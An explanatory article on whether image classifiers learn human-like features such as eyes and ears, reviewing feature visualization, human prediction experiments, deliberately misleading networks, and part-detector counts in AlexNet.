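# Do image classifiers learn human-like features such as eyes and ears, and what does that show about how they reason?

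## Image classifiers, their features, and what counts as reasoning

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "Samoyed", "vase" or "sea snake". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure tunes these numbers on example pictures. Researchers who examined the inner elements of these networks often found some that respond to eyes, ears, wheels or windows, even though the training pictures were labelled only with the name of the thing shown.

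It is tempting to conclude that such a network recognises a dog much as a person might, by picking out the ears and the snout and putting them together. That conclusion bundles a claim about what the network represents with a claim about the procedure that leads from those representations to the label, and the first can be true while the second is false. ("Human-like" has a modest sense in this debate: a feature is human-like if people have a word for it and would mostly agree on where it occurs.)

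### From pixels to scores

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

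Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights, $b$ the constant and $y$ the unit's activation, the number it passes on.

For example, a unit might take as its four inputs the brightnesses of a 2-by-2 block of pixels, with weight +1 on the two left pixels, −1 on the two right ones, and $b = 0$. If the block is bright on the left (0.9 and 0.9) and dark on the right (0.1 and 0.1), the activation is 1.6. An evenly lit block gives a total of 0 at any brightness, and a block that is dark on the left and bright on the right gives −1.6, which the cut-off turns into 0. The unit therefore detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. Such an edge is the unit's feature, the field's term for a property of the input that a unit responds to.

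The next layer's units take these activations as inputs, and so on up to the last layer, which gives one score per label. The classifier picks the label with the highest score. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) list some of the scores for a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. They also use the Samoyed to explain why classification takes many layers. Two Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can have very similar ones. A single weighted sum of raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together while also separating the Samoyed from the wolf.

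Before training, the scores are useless. The training program runs a few labelled images through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. It then computes how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with new batches of images until the error stops falling. The error depends only on the final scores, so no term in it rewards a unit for detecting an ear.

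The labelled images usually come from ImageNet, a collection introduced in 2009. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" normally refers to a smaller benchmark from 2012 with 1,000 categories. That benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied most of the labels (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016). The labels name classes of object, such as "sandwich" or "leopard", and don't mark where an animal's eyes are.

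More than 100 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Training a network to tell so many breeds apart favors units that detect the shapes of ears and snouts unusually strongly, because those units reduce its error. A large number of dog-part detectors may therefore reflect the choice of labels as much as any general tendency of neural networks.

Most of the experiments use one of two network designs. One is the convolutional network, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. Units are arranged in sheets, and all the units in a sheet share one set of weights, called a filter, so they detect the same feature at every position in the image. The sheet's activations form a feature map, or channel. Between these layers are pooling layers, where each unit typically passes on the largest activation in a small neighbourhood. This preserves the information that a feature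 is present but loses some precision about where it is. The region of the image that can influence a unit's activation is its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. An early unit cannot respond to a whole dog's head if the head is larger than its receptive field.

The vision transformer lacks this restriction. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and added to it a second list that depends on the patch's position. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The patches then exchange information through self-attention. For each patch, the network scores how well it matches every other patch, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the patches' information. Each layer runs several of these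 operations, or "heads", side by side. The calculation has no built-in measure of distance, so the network has to learn from data even which patches are neighbours.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a vision transformer learns which patches of an image are near each other, since nearby patches end up with similar lists of numbers for their positions. In the lowest layers, some attention heads draw on most of the image, while others stay local, much as early convolutional layers do. Without the built-in structure of a convolutional network, the transformers needed more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and they caught up only with training sets of 14 to 300 million images. This bears on the question of parts and wholes because the progression from small patterns to large ones is partly a consequence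 of the wiring in a convolutional network, whereas a transformer would have to learn it in training.

### Edges, textures, parts, objects

In LeCun and colleagues' version of the textbook account, the first layer detects edges at particular orientations and places. The second detects motifs, which are small arrangements of edges (popular versions put textures in this layer). The third combines motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts. Engineers don't design any of these features.

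The review's wording is more cautious for higher layers. First-layer features "typically represent" edges, but the third layer "may assemble" motifs into parts. The review supports this account mainly by pointing to the hierarchical structure of natural images, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and which deep networks exploit. This makes the account plausible, but it doesn't establish that any given network combines its part detectors this way.

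The idea that vision builds complex features from simpler ones predates image classifiers. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single brain cells in forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple. Many of these responded best to a slit or edge of light at one position and one angle, and turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70, the complex cells, mostly had a preferred angle too but tolerated shifts in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its input from a row of earlier cells with round receptive fields, and a complex cell from several simple cells with the same angle and staggered positions. They also imagined a higher cell, fed by complex cells, that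 would respond to a particular form wherever it appeared. They had not recorded such a cell, and they said their wiring diagrams were tentative and should not be taken literally.

Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) turned the conjecture into a computer simulation. Fukushima knew that the hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because some nerve fibres bypass the simple cells and run straight to complex ones, but he extended it upward as a working hypothesis. His network alternates layers that detect patterns with pooling layers, whose cells respond if any of several neighbouring detectors does. He showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, on a 16-by-16 grid and without labels. Afterwards, each digit activated just one cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared on the grid. Modern convolutional networks also alternate detection and pooling, but they use labels to train all layers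 at once.

Some of the resemblance to brains remained after the change. LeCun and colleagues report that when researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and to a convolutional network, the network's high-level units accounted for half of the variance in the responses of 160-neuron samples from a high visual area of the monkey brain. But two systems can respond similarly to the same pictures and still use those responses differently.

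### Five questions in one phrase

"It learns eyes and ears" can be a claim about any of the following, and the evidence for each is different.

1. Does something inside the network respond when the part is in the picture?
2. Does it respond to that part and to little else?
3. Does the answer depend on it?
4. How does the network combine it with other features?
5. Does all this still hold for images unlike the training photographs?

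It is easier to find a unit that responds to ears than to show that it responds only to ears. To find one, researchers can run many photographs through the network and look for a unit whose activation is high on those with ears. The pictures they later made of what single units respond to are part of the same line of work. But a unit that fires on every dog's ear may also fire on any pointed triangle, and photographs of dogs alone won't reveal this. Hubel and Wiesel had a similar difficulty with a complex cell in the cat. It did not respond to round spots of any size, and they had to try many shapes before they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit. They warned that such trial and error can make a cell's preferred stimulus seem more or less complicated than it is. The same warning applies to artificial units.

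A unit can respond perfectly to ears even if later layers give its activation no weight. To test whether the network depends on the unit, researchers switch it off, which is called ablation, and see whether the output changes. Even a large change doesn't show how the network combines the unit's activation with other features. A network could also use ears to classify sharp daylight photographs but something else for drawings or night scenes, so researchers can't assume that findings from one kind of image apply to another without checking.

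### Three dog classifiers

A toy example shows how little a classifier's features can reveal about how it reasons. Three classifiers each answer either "dog" or "not dog". All three contain the same four units, one each for a dog's eyes, ears, snout and fur. Each unit responds to its feature anywhere in the picture, with an activation between 0 and 1. Each classifier computes a score and answers "dog" if the score exceeds 2.

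The counting classifier adds the eye, ear and snout activations. The arrangement classifier outputs the same sum if the ears lie above the eyes and the eyes above the snout, and 0 otherwise. The fur classifier gives the eye, ear and snout detectors zero weight and outputs three times the fur activation.

| Image | Eyes | Ears | Snout | Fur | Counting | Arrangement | Fur only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
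| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.7, dog | 2.7, dog | 2.7, dog |
| Teapot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3, not dog | 0, not dog | 0.3, not dog |
| Dog's head cut up and shuffled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.7, dog | 0, not dog | 2.7, dog |
| Porcelain dog, no fur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.7, dog | 2.7, dog | 0.3, not dog |
| Ordinary dog, eye unit switched off | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8, not dog | 1.8, not dog | 2.7, dog |

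The three classifiers give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so even a test set of a million would not tell them apart. Inspecting their part detectors would not help either, because the detectors are identical. The shuffled head separates the arrangement classifier from the other two, and the porcelain dog separates the fur classifier. Both altered images are needed because a yes-or-no answer to one picture can divide three classifiers into at most two groups. Switching off the eye unit also identifies the fur classifier, but it cannot distinguish the counting classifier from the arrangement classifier.

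The arrangement classifier can be built from ordinary units. Suppose a unit has weight 1 on ear activations from the top of its receptive field, on eye activations from the middle and on snout activations from the bottom, with the constant $b = -2$. On the ordinary dog its total is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. If any one part is missing from its place, the total falls below zero and the unit does not activate. Fukushima describes such a cell in his sketch of how the neocognitron would recognise the letter A. It responds to three strokes in the right configuration and stops responding if their positions change "beyond some allowance". The larger the allowance, the closer a network comes to counting parts regardless of their position. Real networks may lie anywhere between this and requiring an exact arrangement.

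A classifier may also combine these methods. Suppose a fourth classifier averages the counting score and the fur score. With the eye unit off, the ordinary dog scores (1.8 + 2.7)/2 = 2.25 and is still classified as a dog, so an experimenter who ablates one unit at a time could conclude that the parts play no role. With all three part detectors off, the score is 1.35 and the answer changes. Tests with altered images can also mislead, because cutting up a real photograph creates new edges and breaks up the fur. A wrong answer might be due to that damage rather than the new arrangement.

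Reasoning here means the procedure that differs between these classifiers, namely which features the network uses and how it combines them to reach an answer. It does not imply conscious thought. This definition is also broader than an older one that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, attribute to the logic-inspired tradition, in which reasoning is sequential and applies rules of inference to symbols. Under the definition used here, even a weighted sum counts as reasoning. This is close to a view that LeCun and colleagues are sympathetic to, that everyday human reasoning consists of "many simultaneous analogies that each contribute plausibility to a conclusion". Philosophers disagree about when an internal state represents something, but the experiments require only that a unit respond reliably to some property of the picture.

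## Pictures of what single units respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. A channel of a convolutional network has one activation for every position, so researchers rank the photographs by either the largest activation or the average. If they use the largest, they also know where in the photograph the unit responded and can crop the picture to that spot. If the nine patches with the highest activations all contain a dog's ear, the unit may be an ear detector.

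What a unit's top photographs have in common is only a candidate for what the unit responds to, because things in photographs tend to occur together. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, and a viewer could not tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the greenery behind them. Whole photographs are even less helpful for vision transformers. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a feature in their early layers often responds in only a few of an image's patches, sometimes just one, so collecting the top patches is better than collecting the top images.

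A short list of top images also leaves out whatever the unit responds to less strongly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a tool that displays every activation of a network as it processes live webcam video. The nine photographs that activated one channel most strongly suggested that it detected dog faces. On live video, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, although none of the nine photographs contained a flower.

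### Tracing an activation back to pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which details inside an image patch had caused a unit to activate. Their tool, the deconvolutional network, runs the trained network's operations in reverse, from one activation down to the pixels. Pooling is hard to reverse because it loses the position of each maximum, so the program records these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call "switches", during the forward pass.

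1. Pass a photograph through the network, choose one activation, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling by returning each value to the position in its switch and filling the other positions with zeros. If a 2-by-2 neighbourhood held 0.2 and 0.9 in its top row and 0.1 and 0.4 below, the value goes back to the top right corner.
3. Replace negative values by zero, as the network itself does.
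4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to estimate the activity in the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

The image resembles a small piece of the photograph, with the details that contributed most to the activation standing out. It also keeps some of the photograph's layout, because the switches come from that photograph. Each image explains only one activation on one input. To show what the unit responds to more generally, Zeiler and Fergus made these images for a feature map's nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation set and printed them beside the original patches.

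Their network had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and they displayed a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. The feature maps in layer 4 were more specific to certain classes. One responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs, and the images exaggerated the dogs' eyes and noses. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The patches that most strongly activated one layer 5 feature map had no obvious common subject, but the images made from them showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

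This is close to the textbook progression from edges to objects, and because Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature maps at random, it is harder to dismiss as a selection of the best cases. However, the names are their own interpretations of the pictures. To check the pictures, they slid a grey square across a photograph and measured what changed in the network. On a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest feature map in layer 5 appeared to respond to the face. When the square covered the face, both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball".

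Their other two examples came out differently. On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to the lettering, but the correct label depended most on the wheel. On a photograph with several objects, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, but the label depended on the dog. These examples matter more for the question of reasoning, because even a correct picture of the most active feature may show something that contributes little to the answer.

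Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network represents a part, such as the left eye, as the same part in different dogs. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part in each, and recorded which units' activations rose or fell. If the network matches the part across dogs, these changes should be similar in all five. They scored the disagreement between each pair of photographs, so a lower score means a more consistent effect. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed squares. In layer 7 the difference almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073). They suggest this may be because the upper layers are separating one breed from another. Five dogs is a small sample, and a detector of dark round spots might produce a similar result, since eyes look alike from dog to dog while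 random squares cover unrelated things.

### Computing a picture from noise

Feature visualization, in the sense the term now usually has, needs no photographs. It uses the training procedure with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the pixels. It starts from random noise, computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Dumitru Erhan and others introduced the idea in 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the basic step in the same form:

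$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure finds an image that no small change would improve, but it may not be the best possible image. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different pictures.

In practice researchers add a penalty for unnatural images. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

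$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_i(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R(x)$ is the penalty and $x^*$ is the image for which the activation minus the penalty is largest.

The choice of penalty affects the picture, as the four-pixel edge detector described earlier shows. It has weight +1 on its two left pixels and −1 on its two right ones. Brightness here is measured from mid-grey, so 0.5 is white and −0.5 is black. Without a penalty or a limit on brightness, the left pixels would grow brighter and the right ones darker for ever. If the penalty is a number $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared brightnesses, the best image has $1/(2\lambda)$ in the left pixels and $-1/(2\lambda)$ in the right ones. For the same unit, $\lambda = 1$ gives a crisp white and black edge, while $\lambda = 5$ gives two barely different greys. Another common penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, would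 also fade the edge, the only thing this unit detects.

Real networks need a penalty because without one the pictures are mostly noise. Yosinski and colleagues say that unpenalised optimization tends to produce extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of common motifs without overall structure. These images activate the unit strongly, but nothing like them occurs in photographs.

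Nobody has fully explained the fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues measured an average activation of 90 for the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges, and only 5.4 for the five for the finest. They hypothesize that later layers use larger weights to compensate for the weak signals. A small change in fine detail would then have a large effect on the units above, and the optimization would favour such changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute the patterns partly to pooling and to filters that move across the image several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated pixel changes.

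Yosinski and colleagues used four remedies. They shrank all pixel values slightly at each step, blurred the image every few steps, set faint pixels to zero, and did the same to pixels that contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of strengths for these remedies, looked at the results, and kept four combinations that complemented each other. The resulting pictures for the label "gorilla" differed visibly in how much fine detail they had, and some showed only sparse outlines. This is a sensible way to get readable pictures, but it also selects for pictures that people recognise, so counting how many look familiar isn't enough to tell whether the features are human-like.

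Olah and colleagues order the options by how strongly they constrain the image. With no constraint, optimization produces noise that activates the unit. With the strongest constraint, the researcher is again searching a collection of photographs, which contain misleading correlations. The intermediate options are penalties on fine detail, random shifts and rotations of the image during optimization (so that only patterns that survive small movements remain), and separate models of what natural images look like. These models give the most photographic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from them or from the classifier. Each picture in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimization steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

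### A face detector in a network without a face label

Yosinski and colleagues applied their live display and their computed pictures to a network nearly identical to AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest of 2012. Its fifth layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 activations. Channel 151 responded to faces. The nine training patches that activated it most strongly were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat in front of the webcam and to lions in a photograph. It kept responding despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. None of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is for faces, although many of the photographs contain them. The network also had detectors for text, flowers, fruit and shoulders.

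This is good evidence that training on object labels can produce a detector for something that has no label. The researchers could vary one thing at a time by moving in front of the camera and watching the channel, which a fixed collection of photographs doesn't allow. Their explanation, that faces are "useful partial information" for the label, is plausible, but displaying the activations doesn't test it. Yosinski and colleagues also note that channels in the later convolutional layers tend to correspond to natural parts, such as wheels and faces. They add that not all features do, so the network might divide up the world differently than people expect.

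### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

A picture can look meaningful without helping the viewer predict how the unit behaves. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) therefore tested such pictures with a prediction task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network from Google that much of this research examines, and made the synthetic pictures with Olah and colleagues' method.

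In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a feature map and one that activated it as little as possible, and had to choose the one with the higher activation. Some trials also showed other pictures for reference, nine from each extreme. These were synthetic in some trials and natural photographs in others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic pictures and 92% with natural photographs, which the researchers had meant as a modest baseline. They were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without either kind of reference picture, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with scores of 72% for synthetic pictures and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, they scored about 65% with a synthetic one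 and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Scores were only slightly higher for feature maps that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage here because the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that natural images are the right test because people want to know how a unit behaves on them. That seems a fair reply about usefulness, but synthetic pictures could still be better at isolating causes, since a synthetic picture might contain only an eye, while a photograph of a dog contains both an eye and a face.

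In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. If reference pictures show what causes the activation, they should help a viewer tell which copy still activates the unit more. The 323 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose correctly in 60% of trials without references and 67% with synthetic pictures, so the synthetic pictures helped a little. They helped no more than natural photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, with which participants scored 66% to 67%.

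InceptionV1 was old by then, and larger networks might have been easier to interpret. In a network with more units, fewer features need to share a unit. Networks trained on more data also agree with people's decisions more often. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, trained on data sets of about one million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. The task was the same as in the first experiment, with the two test photographs again taken from the extremes.

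None of the eight other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With natural photographs as references, all nine scored around 80%, and ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design) and a vision transformer scored slightly lower than InceptionV1. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret. Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. They did not try synthetic pictures on the transformers because they found no method they could justify for those networks.

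They then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs with less extreme activations, such as those at the 99th or 95th percentile. Even a small change lowered the scores considerably, and with synthetic pictures they fell close to chance. The activations had no separate cluster at the top that might have marked a different kind of behaviour. People seem to learn from the pictures what a unit does at its extreme, but rather little about what it does on the ordinary photographs that make up most of a classifier's input.

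All of these experiments measure whether people can match pictures, which they may do without being able to name the feature. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easy feature maps tended to show clear object parts or shapes, but they were also often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not explain them. The experiments also rest on the assumption that each feature belongs to a single unit. If a network spreads a feature over many units, a low score for one unit is weak evidence about whether that feature is human-like.

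### Networks built to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a unit's visualization is entirely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

Their first construction exploits the fact that a computer can easily tell a photograph from a synthetic picture, or from the noise it starts as. They took a trained InceptionV1 and added a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Suppose $F$ is the existing unit for the label "feather" and $D$ is a unit that responds to doughnuts. With a large constant $k$, the added units compute in effect

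$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

Suppose $k = 100$ and a photograph gives $F = 8$ and $D = 3$. Since $E = 1$, $B$ is zero and $C$ is 8, so the new unit $A$ gives 8, just as the feather unit would. On a synthetic image $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ copies the doughnut unit. A researcher who computes a visualization of $A$ will therefore get a doughnut, although $A$ responds to feathers on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues could also make the visualization show the *Mona Lisa* by hard-coding a pattern in place of $D$. They did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

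Visualizations usually drive a unit to far higher activations than any photograph does. The second construction uses this difference and needs no added classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added extra units to a layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, with constants so negative that the units stay at zero for photographs and become active only at those unnaturally high levels. All 512 units in the layer then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

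These networks show that visualizations are not a safe way to inspect a network from an untrusted supplier. But the networks were built deliberately to mislead, so they are not evidence that visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a separate check. If a picture computed for the label "cat" reveals how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in every layer of an unmodified InceptionV1. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

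In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was roughly 0. A visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats, in the units it activated, no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture may well have odd colours and edges. But the low similarity extended into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to object parts, where an ear or an eye should register. This is the most serious result against the method, though the check used only one kind of visualization and only the units for the final labels, which have a known correct answer. It didn't directly test the pictures of part detectors in hidden layers.

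Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. A visualization approximates the input at which a function is largest, which reveals very little about the function's values elsewhere. For example, two units could both reach their maximum of 1 on the same drawing of an ear, and so have the same best image, even if one of them also gives 0.9 for bicycle wheels. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images that activate a unit most and least, and its activations on both, does not guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between the two activations. It does not even guarantee a correct answer on whether the new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees exist only under very strong assumptions about the function, for example that it is constant. These are worst-case results, so trained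 units may be much more predictable than the theorems guarantee, but a researcher would have to establish that by other means.

### Newer methods, and what the pictures are for

Researchers have kept trying to improve the pictures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues aimed to extend the method to deeper networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to directions that combine many units instead of to single units. It uses the usual techniques, which are penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and random transformations at each step. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network. It also argues against using image generators guided by text prompts, because turning an image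 into a prompt loses information, and proposes its own method, EnergyDPS. Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new method to run their layer-by-layer comparison on it, so more natural-looking pictures alone would not answer their criticism.

People who use these pictures have mostly defended them as a source of hypotheses. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and presented it as one building block among several. Researchers who later traced how the units of InceptionV1 connect used it this way. Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical of the pictures, similarly recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm, and always looking at real images as well. They add that real images are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate which photographs activate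 a network's units most strongly.

Olah and colleagues checked what a unit responds to by computing several pictures for it at once and rewarding them for differing from one another. This reward can also put unrelated details, such as eyes, into the pictures. One unit turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things, in this case cats, foxes and cars. Another unit had looked like a detector for the top of a dog's head, because a single computed picture showed two eyes beneath downward curves. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward. Olah and colleagues guessed that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur, and looked through photographs that activated it. The guess was broadly right, and one of the photographs showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to those of dog fur.

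## Counting the part detectors and switching them off

To count part detectors, researchers need photographs with the parts already marked. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used PASCAL-Part, a collection in which annotators outlined parts such as cats' ears and cars' wheels. They merged labels that differed only in position, such as front and back wheels, and dropped very small parts such as eyebrows. That left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. They studied AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's labels and then trained further to detect objects, using a smaller collection. Most of their results concern the 256 filters (or channels) of its fifth and last convolutional layer.

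### Turning a filter into a part detector

A filter's feature map usually has several peaks. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated each peak as a detection of the part and used the activation there as the detection's strength. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the annotated box was at least 40% of the total area the two boxes covered.

They scored each filter by average precision. A program goes through the filter's detections from strongest to weakest, tracking the fraction of detections so far that are correct (precision) and the fraction of the marked parts, such as ears, found so far (recall). Average precision is the precision averaged over levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. A filter scores highly for ears only if it responds to most ears and to little else.

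On their own, the filters located parts poorly because the receptive field of a layer 5 filter covers most of the object, so the box around a peak on an ear contains most of the cat. For each filter and part, the researchers fitted a small linear model that moved and resized the box, using the position of the peak and the 3-by-3 block of activations around it. This raised the score of the best single filter, averaged over the 105 parts, from 6.1 to 19.0.

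They also tested filters in groups, because one filter may respond to a wheel seen from the side and another to a wheel seen at an angle. The 256 filters can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random groups of about five filters, scores each group by its average precision, and makes new groups by recombining the better ones with a few random changes. After 100 rounds the average score was 24.2, with about 19 filters per part. Taking the same number of filters with the best individual scores gave only 18.8, because those filters often responded to the same version of the part.

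The researchers also gave the network an advantage by cropping each picture to the object, which limited false detections from the background, and by using pictures from its training set.

### Thirty-four parts out of 105

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as present in the network if the best group of layer 5 filters scored above 30. Of the 105 parts, 34 met that standard. The scores for some individual parts, again for the best group of filters in each layer, show which kinds of parts meet it.

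| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 59.1 |
| Cat's ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 20.3 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Horse's ear | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 58.2 |
| Horse's torso | 49.6 | 56.8 | 72.3 |
| Body of a bottle | 73.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |

Heads easily pass the detection test, but cats' ears and eyes do not. Eyes score higher in layer 2 than in layer 5, so the little eye detection there is may come from filters for small dark spots. Detecting a person's head did not require a group of filters, since one layer 5 filter did as well as any combination.

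The bottom two rows suggest that even 34 is too high, because some of those parts would have passed without a real part detector. Layer 1 filters respond to simple patterns, such as edges, in tiny areas of the image, yet they score 49.6 on horses' torsos and 73.6 on the bodies of bottles. In a picture cropped to the object, a large part is nearly always in the same place, so the box-fitting model can find it from almost any activation.

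If false detections are ignored, some group of filters found more than half of the marked examples for 71 of the 105 parts. The stricter count of 34 includes only parts for which the filters responded to little else.

Larger parts tended to score higher (correlation 0.7), though wheels and human heads scored well despite being fairly small. The further training in object detection had little effect on the average. AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's labels scored 23.2 in layer 5, compared with 24.2 for the main network. A version trained to classify scenes scored 18.1.

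### What people see in the filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out some parts that people can name, such as car door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked how many filters respond to any nameable part. For each of the 4,096 pairs of a layer 5 filter and a kind of object, an expert looked at the ten pictures of that object that activated the filter most. If the highlighted regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the expert named it. Where two experts judged the same pairs, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

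For the average kind of object, 18 of the 256 filters (7%) responded to a part. About 8 (3%) responded to background such as grass or sky, and about 26 (10%) responded to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or a group of parts. The experts mostly saw no common theme in the remaining 200 or so.

The 200 filters may still respond to something nameable in other pictures. A filter for dogs' faces, for example, would probably count as having no theme in pictures of cars, because it would have nothing to respond to. A filter's name may also be right for only one kind of object. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

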